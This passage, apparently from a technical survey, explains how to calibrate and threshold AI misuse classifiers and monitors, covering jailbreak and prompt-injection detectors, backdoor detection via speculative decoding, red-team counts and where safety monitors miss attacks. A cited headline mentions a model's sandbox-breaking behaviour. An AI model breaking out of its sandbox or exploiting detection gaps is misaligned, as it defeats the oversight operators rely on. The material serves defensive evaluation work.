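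The formula for weighted losses is also less reliable for large networks. It assumes that the weights affect scores on new cases as they affect the lowest training loss, but a network that fits every training case perfectly has almost no loss left to weight. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What You See is What You Get* with photographs of celebrities, where the networks did worst on blond men. Sampling that group more often in ordinary training did little for accuracy on new photographs, but it worked as intended with differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example. The paper also proves that calibration carries over from training data to new data under such stable methods. The experiment measured accuracy, not calibration, but it suggests that dividing the odds by 10 may not undo a weight of 10, so it is safer to rely on fresh labelled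 cases.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Recalibration applies the post-processing idea deliberately. The developer leaves the trained classifier as it is and uses fresh labelled cases to fit a simple function of its scores, choosing the function with the lowest cross-entropy. In Platt scaling, as Guo and colleagues describe it for neural networks, the function acts on the logit *z*:

new score = σ(*az* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns a logit back into a probability.

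Here *a* stretches or compresses the logits, and *b* shifts them all by the same amount. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number *T*, the temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that for two classes this is Platt scaling with *b* = 0. A temperature above 1 then pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The method also works with more than two classes. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes fitting *T* as a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a value that is only locally the best.

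Temperature scaling, which adjusts scores with a single fitted number, often removes most of the calibration error on familiar data. It reduced ConvNeXt's error from 9.4% to 1.6% in tests by Hekler and colleagues, and reduced the error of the six chat models in Yibo Hu's study by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The chat models' original scores were so extreme that the fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.62 at 9.0.

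Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't fix a classifier's poor ranking of cases. For two classes, it also leaves every score on the same side of 0.5. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) applied it to the probabilities that the chat model GPT-5.5 stated when judging whether texts contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack an AI system. The fitted temperature was 1.591. A threshold low enough to catch every attack in the sample still flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts, as it would have at any temperature.

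Temperature scaling also cannot correct a general tendency to flag too much or too little. In Yibo Hu's study, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and had the highest temperature. Dividing its logits by 9 lowers its confidence to a suitable level but reverses none of its verdicts. Platt scaling can shift the scores through *b*, which would bring some of the wrongly flagged items below 0.5.

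Platt scaling's two parameters may be too few to correct a classifier. Platt scaling doesn't change the logistic regression on two overlapping distributions, because its output is another logistic regression on the same feature and the original already had the lowest loss of any such model. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases instead of a curve, would correct that classifier. It also did better than temperature scaling for every image model that Hekler and colleagues tested on familiar data, but its flexibility means it needs more labelled cases to fit reliably.

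Recalibration must use cases the classifier was not trained on. If a network classifies all its training cases correctly, more extreme scores always lower the loss on them, so a temperature fitted on those cases would be well below 1 and would worsen the overconfidence on new ones. The recalibration cases must also resemble the traffic, including in the share that are harmful. Yibo Hu concludes that a deployment can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on held-out data. With half of the held-out items harmful, that is true only for traffic in which half the requests are harmful.

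The base-rate correction adds a constant to the logit, which is −6.9 when the share of harmful requests goes from one in two to one in a thousand. Temperature scaling has no constant to adjust, so it cannot make this correction. Platt scaling could learn it from labelled traffic, but at that rate 10,000 randomly chosen requests would contain only about ten harmful ones. An operator with few labels may therefore prefer to fit the temperature on balanced data and then apply the correction by formula. For a judge with a fitted temperature of 3, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 on the balanced data and about 0.005 on traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful.

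## Checking the probabilities near the threshold

To check whether a recalibrated classifier's scores match the frequency of harm in the traffic it will screen, the operator has to label some of that traffic and compare. Scores near the threshold matter most, because an error there can change what the system does. With a threshold of 0.2, the system is right to pass a request that scores 0.001 whether its real chance of harm is 0.1% or 1%.

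### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram. The operator sorts labelled cases into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots one point per bin, with the bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that are harmful on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high.

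Classifier C gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.0001, so it has two points on a reliability diagram. At a score of 0.9, the harmful share is 0.4, which puts the point far below the diagonal. At 0.0001, the harmful share is 0.002, twenty times what the score implies, but the point appears to lie on the diagonal because both numbers are so small. Most traffic gets scores near zero, so linear axes crowd nearly all the cases into one corner, while logarithmic axes spread them out. It also helps to put the edge of a bin exactly at the threshold, because a bin that spans the threshold mixes cases the system blocks with cases it lets through.

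The expected calibration error (ECE) from the previous section reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |h_b − s_b|,

where bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *n* cases, with a harmful share of *h_b* and an average score of *s_b*.

Wide bins make the ECE too low, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the cases in a bin score 0.45 and 55% of those are harmful, while the other half score 0.55 and 45% of those are harmful. Every score is off by 10 percentage points, but the bin's average score and its share of harmful cases are both 50%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

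Narrow bins inflate expected calibration error (ECE) because each bin holds few cases, so its harmful share can differ from its average score by chance alone. Among 100 cases with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5, the harmful share will differ from 50% by about 4 percentage points on average. ECE uses absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. An ECE of 3% on a benchmark of a few hundred items may be mostly noise.

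### A low average and a wrong decision

Suppose an operator wants to block requests with at least a 20% chance of harm. The classifier gives 0.1% of the traffic a score of 0.5, but only 5% of those requests are harmful. All its other scores are exact. The ECE is

0.001 × |0.05 − 0.5| = 0.00045,

which looks excellent. Yet the system blocks every request in that band, and by the operator's own rule it should block none of them. Out of a million requests, it blocks 1,000 in order to stop 50 harmful ones.

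The opposite mistake gives the same ECE. If 0.1% of requests score 0.05 but half of them are harmful, the system lets through 500 harmful requests per million. A threshold of 0.2 suits an operator who considers a missed harm four times as bad as a false alarm. For that operator, blocking the overrated requests is as bad as 750 extra false alarms, and passing the underrated ones is as bad as 1,500. A classifier that overstated the risk of every request by 0.00045 would also have an ECE of 0.00045, although the error would change hardly any decisions.

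An operator can fix this by labeling cases from the band. If the operator labels 200 of the requests that score about 0.5 and finds 10 harmful, the 95% interval for the band's harm rate is about 2% to 9%, well below 20%. The operator would have to label about 200,000 requests sampled at random from all traffic to get 200 from this band.

### Cutoff Calibration Error

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025), Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues say that a calibration measure should be possible to estimate from a finite sample, and that a small value should guarantee good decisions.

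ECE meets the second requirement but generally not the first. Many classifiers give almost every case its own score, so each score has only one labelled case, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. Binning avoids this problem only by assuming that nearby scores have similar harm rates. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method that uses *n* labelled cases to produce a classifier and guarantees a low ECE whatever the distribution. Unless the outcomes are almost certain, nearly all the classifier's outputs must fall on at most *n*² distinct scores. ECE remains usable for language models that give only about ten distinct scores, like some that Bista and colleagues tested.

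Distance to calibration is the smallest average change in the scores that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated, and it can be estimated from a sample. But a classifier with a small distance can still lead to terrible decisions. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three-quarters of the cases in a queue are harmful, and the classifier gives 0.74 to every harmful case and 0.76 to every harmless one. Moving each score by 0.01, to 0.75, would make it calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. Yet a threshold of 0.75 flags all the harmless cases and passes all the harmful ones.

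A low training loss doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities near a threshold. Błasiok and colleagues connected training to smooth calibration error, and this error and distance to calibration bound each other up to a constant and a square. Both measures can be small even when a classifier makes opposite errors at nearly equal scores, and a hard threshold can fall exactly between those scores.

Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which looks at ranges of scores:

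Cutoff Calibration Error = the largest value, over all intervals *I*, of |E[(*y* − *s*) · 1{*s* in *I*}]|.

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, and 1{*s* in *I*} is 1 if the score *s* lies in the interval *I* and 0 otherwise. Classifier C's worst interval is the one around 0.9, where the scores imply 180 harmful requests but there are only 80. Dividing the difference of 100 by 10,000 requests gives 0.010. The measure is about 0.195 for the queue with scores of 0.74 and 0.76, so it reveals the problem there.

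The operator can estimate it without bins by sorting the labelled cases by score and keeping a running total of *y* − *s*. The estimate is the largest difference between any two values of the running total, divided by the number of cases.

The guarantee for decisions follows from a short argument. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of τ and a missed harm has a loss of 1 − τ, so that τ is the right threshold for true probabilities. Flagging a case then gains *y* − τ compared with letting it pass. Lowering the cut-off to *t* changes the decision only for cases that score between *t* and τ. There, *s* is below τ, so *y* − τ is smaller than *y* − *s*. The average gain from lowering the cut-off is therefore no more than the calibration error on that interval. The same reasoning applies to a higher cut-off. The published bound is twice the Cutoff Calibration Error, which allows for rules that flag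 low scores instead of high ones.

| Measure | Can a sample estimate it? | What a small value guarantees at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Only if the classifier gives few distinct scores | No other rule based on the scores would do much better |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | Yes | No other cut-off on the scores would do much better |
| Distance to calibration | Yes | Nothing |

ECE's guarantee is broader because it also covers rules few operators would want, such as flagging only scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Rossellini and colleagues also simulated 100 logistic regressions, each fitted to 500 cases, and made decisions at a threshold of 0.35. Small values of ECE and Cutoff Calibration Error were associated with near-optimal decisions, while distance to calibration was only noisily related to decision quality.

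With enough labelled cases, isotonic regression brings Cutoff Calibration Error close to zero for any distribution, a guarantee that Platt scaling lacks.

Cutoff Calibration Error can also hide a large error in a rare band, because it averages over all traffic. Requests that score 0.5 but are harmful 5% of the time add at most 0.00045 to it. To bound the error within the band, the operator must divide by the band's share of traffic, here 0.1%, which gives 0.45. The sampling guarantee is also too loose for errors this small. With 95% confidence, the estimate from *n* labelled cases is within about 22/√*n* of the true value, or 0.22 for 10,000 cases. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.00045 would take about 2.5 billion cases. Actual errors are usually far smaller than this bound, which has to hold for every distribution, but a random sample of 10,000 requests would still contain only about ten from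 the band.

### Errors that cancel between groups

A band of scores can pass the check overall even when the groups within it fail. In the earlier example with two language groups, Classifier B's score of 0.4 implied 40 harmful requests in each group, but there were 20 in English and 60 in other languages. These errors cancel when the groups are combined.

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) measures a group's error by taking the absolute gap between the actual and predicted number of harmful cases at each score, then adding up the gaps. The multicalibration error is the largest group error. At Classifier B's score of 0.4, it is 20 cases. Huang and colleagues write that calibration alone "guarantees surprisingly little", because it only requires predictions to be right on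 average across all cases.

The groups can overlap, so a request might be both in French and about chemistry. Hu's argument that no imperfect classifier can be calibrated in every group still applies, so someone has to choose the groups. Reasonable candidates are groups that might differ in risk, such as those defined by language, customer, or type of command.

Checking more groups, or smaller ones, requires more labels. According to Huang and colleagues, the best achievable error per case shrinks with the number of cases *T* as *T*^(−1/2) for ordinary calibration on a fixed distribution, but only as *T*^(−1/3) for multicalibration in the worst case. Ignoring constants, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many cases for ordinary calibration and 1,000 times as many for multicalibration. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an operator checks 20 calibrated groups with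 95% intervals, on average one will fail by chance.

### Harm below the threshold

All these checks assume that the labelled cases represent the traffic, but many operators label only the cases that their system flags. This creates a selective labels problem, in which the system's decisions determine which outcomes the operator observes. Suppose an operator runs Classifier B with a threshold of 0.3, reviews all 200 flagged requests and finds that 80 are harmful, as their score of 0.4 implies. The review provides no evidence about the other 9,800 requests, which have a score of 0.002. If 2% of those were harmful instead of 0.2%, the system would miss 196 harmful requests instead of about 20, and the review would still find the same 80.

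An operator cannot tell from flagged cases alone whether the threshold should be lower, because none of them scored below it. Recalibrating the classifier on these cases means extrapolating to lower scores. The operator can monitor the distribution of scores without labels, but needs labeled cases from below the threshold to learn how much harm goes unflagged.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests gives an estimate of how many harmful ones the system missed. Suppose a system flags 10,000 of a million requests, and a reviewer labels a random 990 of the remaining 990,000 and finds one harmful. Each reviewed request represents 1,000 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 1,000 missed harmful requests. The exact 95% confidence interval for the harmful rate is about 0.0026% to 0.56%, or about 25 to 5,600 missed harmful requests.

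This uncertainty also affects the true-positive rate. If 4,000 of the flagged requests were harmful, the system caught 80% of all harmful requests by the central estimate, but 99% or 42% at the ends of the interval. An operator who reported only the central figure would hide that the filter could be either excellent or poor.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A reviewer can get more from the same number of labels by sampling some cases more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. In inverse-probability weighting, each audited case counts in proportion to how unlikely it was to enter the sample. If case *i* had probability π_*i* of selection, then

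estimated number of harmful cases = Σ *y_i* / π_*i*, summed over the audited cases.

A harmful case adds 1/π_*i* with probability π_*i* and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average as long as none of the probabilities is zero.

Suppose the 1,000 missed harms are spread unevenly, with 800 among the 10,000 or so unflagged requests in a band just below the threshold of 0.2, and 200 among the other 980,000. A uniform audit of 990 requests would include only about ten from the band, and its estimate of the missed harms would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1,000. The best split of the same 990 requests takes 160 from the band and 830 from the rest. This samples the band at 16 times its share of the unflagged traffic and reduces the standard error to about 530.

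Oversampling also helps because a small change in the threshold would affect requests in the band just below it. With 160 labeled requests, 13 of them harmful, the 95% interval for the band's harm rate is about 4% to 14%. The operator then has good evidence that fewer than 20% of these requests are harmful and that letting them pass follows the rule, which ten labels could not establish.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring requests. Each audited request there represents about 1,180 requests, so a single harmful case adds about 1,180 to the estimate. A reviewer who skipped the low scores would get a stable estimate, but it would leave out every harm that the classifier confidently scored low. A reliability diagram needs the same weights whenever cases within a bin had different chances of selection.

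### When an audit finds nothing

An audit often finds no harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Finding no harm in *n* cases therefore gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. For 990 cases the bound is about 0.3%, or up to about 3,000 missed harms among 990,000 requests.

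To show that the rate is below one in a million, a reviewer needs about three million labels with no harmful cases or labelling mistakes. At one minute per label, this takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The audit is likely to succeed only if the real rate is well below the target. Three million cases would include no harmful ones about 74% of the time if the real rate were one in ten million, but only 5% of the time if it were one in a million.

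Oversampling reduces the number of labels needed only if the scores indicate where the harm is. If the remaining harms are scattered among millions of requests with scores near zero, reviewers can't use the scores to choose which of those requests to label.

### Estimating rare harm from a model's structure

Sampling treats the AI system as a black box. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, wants to calculate rare risks from the model's inner workings instead. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that proposes actions and a detector that classifies each action as catastrophic or not. The goal is to estimate the probability that the detector flags the model's action on a random input from a specified distribution, even when billions of samples would contain no flagged action. The detector serves as the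 harm classifier, so the estimate leaves out any harm it misses.

Suppose the detector fires only if an action is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If a researcher can find the internal feature behind each one, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, they can estimate the probability that the detector fires as (1/100)^20 = 10^(−40), without having to find an input that triggers all 20. But this assumes that the features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

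A more systematic version starts with a description of the inputs, such as a Gaussian distribution, and approximates how each layer of the network transforms that distribution. The result at the last layer is an estimate of how often the detector fires.

ARC first tested related ideas on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton chose words and word fragments that the models ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each method only 65,536. One of their methods split each internal state into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them, which turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches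 for inputs likely to trigger the output and corrects the estimate with the same kind of weights as an audit. ARC hopes to avoid having to find such inputs.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same problem and found that importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest outputs, so its estimate was zero. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, make a one-in-a-billion event. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombining internal states could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias an operator may prefer when the harm would be catastrophic.

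ARC's main advance is an algorithm from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm tracks the averages and correlations in each layer, along with higher-order statistics that measure departures from a Gaussian, without running the network on any input. With about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, with a typical error under 30%. For probabilities that small, plain sampling with the same computation is worse than guessing zero.

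None of this yet applies to a trained model on real traffic. Training creates structure that the algorithm does not track, and the algorithm is also less accurate in deeper networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the step to trained networks still to come. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use the structure that training creates, and that it has spent very little time on real-world inputs. ARC is willing to learn about those inputs from samples, reasoning that nothing has shaped the world to look safe, as training may have done to a model.

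The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also opened the problem to outsiders, promising at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, used 16-layer networks, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and sees a significant probability that, if the approach fails, this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

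## Choosing the threshold

An operator who has checked the scores still has to choose a threshold. They can base it on how bad each kind of error is, or set it to produce the number of false alarms they will tolerate. They can also limit an error rate, such as the share of harmful requests missed, and use a statistical method that keeps the average rate below that limit. These approaches need different information, and most developers of misuse classifiers start from the number of false alarms.

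### From the costs of errors

Let *a* be the cost of a false alarm and *b* the cost of a missed harm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a case is harmful with probability *p*, acting on it costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average, and letting it pass costs *pb*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed harm has a loss of 99, the threshold is 0.01. At that probability, flagging and not flagging both have an expected loss of 0.99. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, and the base rate does not appear because a calibrated *p* already reflects it.

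The costs depend on what the system does with a flagged case. Sending a request to a weaker model annoys an innocent user less than refusing it does, so *a* is smaller and the threshold should be lower. If the system sends every flagged case to a reviewer, each one adds a review cost *r*, whether or not it is harmful. If reviewers stop a fraction *d* of the harms they see, the threshold becomes *r*/(*db*). In the test of Claude Code's auto mode, paid human testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. With reviewers like that, the threshold should be about seven times as high as with perfect ones, because they would miss most of the harms sent to them.

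The rule fails when the scores are wrong. Suppose a million requests fall into three groups: 980,000 with a true probability of harm of 0.0001, 15,000 with 0.003, and 5,000 with 0.05. A false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative a loss of 99, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.01.

| Scores | Requests flagged | False alarms | Harmful requests missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
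| Correct | 5,000 | 4,750 | 143 | 18,907 |
| Ten times too high | 20,000 | 19,705 | 98 | 29,407 |
| Ten times too low | 0 | 0 | 393 | 38,907 |

With scores ten times too low, the operator is running a classifier that never flags anything. Errors of this size are common. Scores become about ten times too high when harm becomes ten times rarer, and a classifier trained on balanced data can be off by more. The scores rank inputs in the same order in all three rows, so an operator who knew the factor could restore the lowest cost by moving the threshold to 0.1 when scores are too high or 0.001 when they are too low.

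Misjudging how bad a missed harm is does the same damage as a wrong score. If a missed harm is really 990 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is about 0.001. An operator can perhaps estimate what a needless refusal costs from the customers who leave, but nobody can estimate the harm of helping someone build a biological weapon to within a factor of ten. The probabilities that the rule needs also become harder to check as the harm gets worse. If the operator considers a missed case a million times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is one in a million, and showing that a group of requests is below that level takes about three million labels with no harmful cases, as calculated in the previous section.

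In its public reasoning about its Fable models, Anthropic makes this kind of trade-off but doesn't quantify it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It blocks a large fraction of the "low-risk dual use" category, which it doesn't find highly concerning, so that fewer high-risk requests get through. Anthropic can adjust this safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

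The same document also judges the harm from a miss relative to what attackers can already do. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding a software vulnerability only if other widely available models cannot find it. In the rule, *b* is therefore small for help that an attacker could get elsewhere, and it changes as other models improve.

### From a false-alarm budget

An operator who cannot say how bad each kind of error is can instead use a fitted threshold, which is set to give a chosen false-positive rate on a sample of harmless cases. For a rate of 1% and a sample of 1,000, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, so that ten cases exceed it.

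This method needs only a ranking, so scores that are all ten times too high still work. It also doesn't need harmful examples, which can make it the only practical choice. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a language model and sets off with a secret trigger. Many services run a small model that drafts the next few tokens and a large one that accepts or rejects them. The large model usually rejects more of the draft when a backdoor in it is set off. The defender has no examples of triggered queries, so SpecGuard measures the acceptance rate on harmless traffic and raises an alarm when a query's rate is too far outside the normal range.

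A false-alarm budget doesn't determine how much harm the system catches. One classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% might catch 95% of the attacks, and another with the same rate might catch 5%. The budget does imply how many times worse a missed harm is than a false alarm, and an operator can check whether they agree with that ratio. Suppose they label some requests that score just above the threshold and find that 20% are harmful. Flagging these requests produces four false alarms for each harm caught, so they are treating a missed harm as four times as bad as a false alarm. If they think it is 99 times as bad, their budget is too small.

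A lower limit on the false-positive rate requires a larger sample of harmless cases. An operator who sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample needs at least 299 harmless cases to be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is below 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The arithmetic is the same as for an audit that finds no harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces such minimum sample sizes to Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that limits one kind of error and then minimizes the other.

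The sample also has to be harmless. Operators often fit the threshold to ordinary traffic, assuming that nearly all of it is benign. If 0.2% of the traffic is harmful, a threshold that flags 0.1% of it must miss at least half of the harmful traffic, even if the classifier ranks every harmful item above every benign one.

A false-positive rate also depends on what the operator counts. If a classifier independently flags 1% of harmless requests, it will interrupt 18% of harmless conversations of 20 requests. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a larger ambiguity in a system that could allow a request, deny it or refer it to a reviewer. Counting referrals as detections gave a false-positive rate of 11.70%, with 94.77% of attacks caught. When only denials counted, the same run had a false-positive rate of 1.51% and caught 0.80% of attacks.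 Neither pair of figures shows that the system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer.

### From a limit on risk

Conformal risk control lets the operator limit the harm missed, and it accounts for the size of the sample. Suppose an operator wants to miss at most 5% of harmful requests and has 100 labelled harmful ones. The method allows the threshold to miss only four of them, even though five would be 5% of the sample, so the threshold goes at the fifth-lowest score. A new harmful request from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, and the system misses it only if it lands in the lowest five, which has a chance of 5/101, or 4.95%. If the threshold missed five of the sample, the chance would be 6/101, or 5.9%.

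Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend this argument to other losses. Let λ be how cautious the system is, so that a higher λ means a lower threshold. Each case *i* has a loss *L_i*(λ) of at most *B*, which never rises as λ rises. The operator computes the average loss *R*(λ) on *n* labelled cases and picks the smallest λ for which

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) · *R*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

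The expected loss on the next case is guaranteed to be at most α. This holds for any classifier, however poor its scores, and for samples of any size. In the example, the loss is 1 for a missed request and 0 for a caught one, so the condition becomes (number missed + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05.

The proof starts with a hypothetical person who can see all *n* + 1 cases, including the new one, and picks the smallest λ that brings their average loss to α or below. The new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most α. The operator cannot see the new case, so the term *B*/(*n* + 1) treats it as the worst possible one. This makes the operator's choice at least as cautious, and more caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α. For independent cases without tied scores, it is also at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1), so the method is only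 slightly more cautious than necessary.

A strict limit requires many harmful examples. With fewer than 19, no threshold can meet the 5% condition, so the system has to flag everything. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. An operator could instead use a random sample of traffic to limit the share of all traffic that is both harmful and missed. But if one request in a thousand is harmful, the operator could meet a limit of 0.5% without flagging anything. A limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labeled requests.

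The guarantee is an average over repeated use of the whole procedure, including the random choice of the sample as well as the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An operator who draws one sample and keeps the resulting threshold may therefore miss more harmful requests than the limit allows. In the example with 100 harmful requests, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate exceeds 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each polyp that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits must have been over the limit.

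A stricter version limits the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a threshold that misses too many harmful requests. With the same 100 requests, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5% can let the threshold miss only one of them instead of four.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on language models, mainly as ways of limiting false alarms. The monitor follows a reply or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time a safety score crosses the threshold, so a harmless conversation counts as at most one false alarm. On two datasets of harmful interactions, the false-alarm rates stayed within their limits. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful cases in the dataset for which its classifier had special training, but fewer than 80% in a set of red-team conversations, in which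 people had deliberately tried to get harmful replies. A test on mathematics problems, where the aim was to catch wrong solutions, also showed that limiting false alarms does not guarantee a high detection rate. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a monitor using a model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while one using the answering model's own token probabilities caught about half at the same limit.

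Both versions require a loss that never rises as the threshold falls. The total cost from the cost rule does not qualify, because a lower threshold reduces missed harms but adds false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for an operator who chooses among *m* fixed thresholds. The expected loss can still exceed the limit, but only by an amount of order √(log *m*/*n*). For 100 thresholds and 10,000 labelled cases, this is about 0.02, ignoring constants, which is more than many operators would accept as the limit itself.

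A system can also meet an overall limit while failing badly on one part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice, and argues for separate thresholds and limits for different fields, such as the target of an action, a credential or a command. Suppose one attack in ten changes the recipient of a payment. If the system misses 30% of those attacks and 2% of all others, it misses 4.8% overall and meets a 5% limit.

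All of these guarantees depend on exchangeability, so new cases must come from the same source as the sample. This is much more plausible for harmless users, who have no reason to change their behaviour when a threshold changes, than for attackers. The harmful sample usually comes from red-teamers or past attacks, while new attackers can see what the system blocks and try something else. Operators most want a limit on missed harm, but that limit depends on the less plausible assumption. When conditions change and the thresholds stay fixed, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* reports only observed error rates and claims no guarantee.

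### What developers do

Developers of misuse classifiers generally choose a false-positive rate that their users will tolerate, then have people attack the system to test whether it catches enough misuse. They seem to have little trust in the probabilities that models output.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers set their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Red-teamers then used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting the model that get past its safeguards. The paper counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

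Red-teamers tested two designs with the same 0.1% budget. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, which is about half the rate. This difference may be due to chance, since even at the older design's rate, red-teamers would find two or fewer in 226,000 queries about one time in five. Red-teaming is a slow way to measure how much a threshold misses, and its results depend on the attackers' skill.

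In a later two-stage system, the researchers instead set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. This agrees with the cost rule, since a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation.

On Anthropic's own traffic, the two designs refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.1% on WildChat. The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is the most precise recent figure for a deployed design, but it includes correct refusals. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, and nobody outside the company can tell how much lower it is.

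The figures for the Fable models are less precise. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards at launch triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. The figure is also per session, and if a session has 20 requests and each triggers independently, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests.

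Since then, Anthropic has mostly published relative changes instead of absolute levels. An update in August 2026 made biology-related requests fall back to a weaker model about 85% less often. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

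A classifier may block fewer requests because it has improved or because its threshold was raised, but raising the threshold lets more harm through. Anthropic says that for the August update it rewrote the rules defining harmful content, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests. It also says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust as Fable 5.1's. An outsider would need the true-positive rates before and after each change to confirm this.

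### When a budget fitted to curated prompts meets real users

The false-alarm budget depends on a representative sample. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens without one. The study tested four detectors that identify jailbreak prompts from a model's internal states or gradients, using four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also included a simpler detector that measures how improbable the text is. The attacks came from twelve published families, including prompts with machine-optimised strings attached, translated requests and persuasive rewordings.

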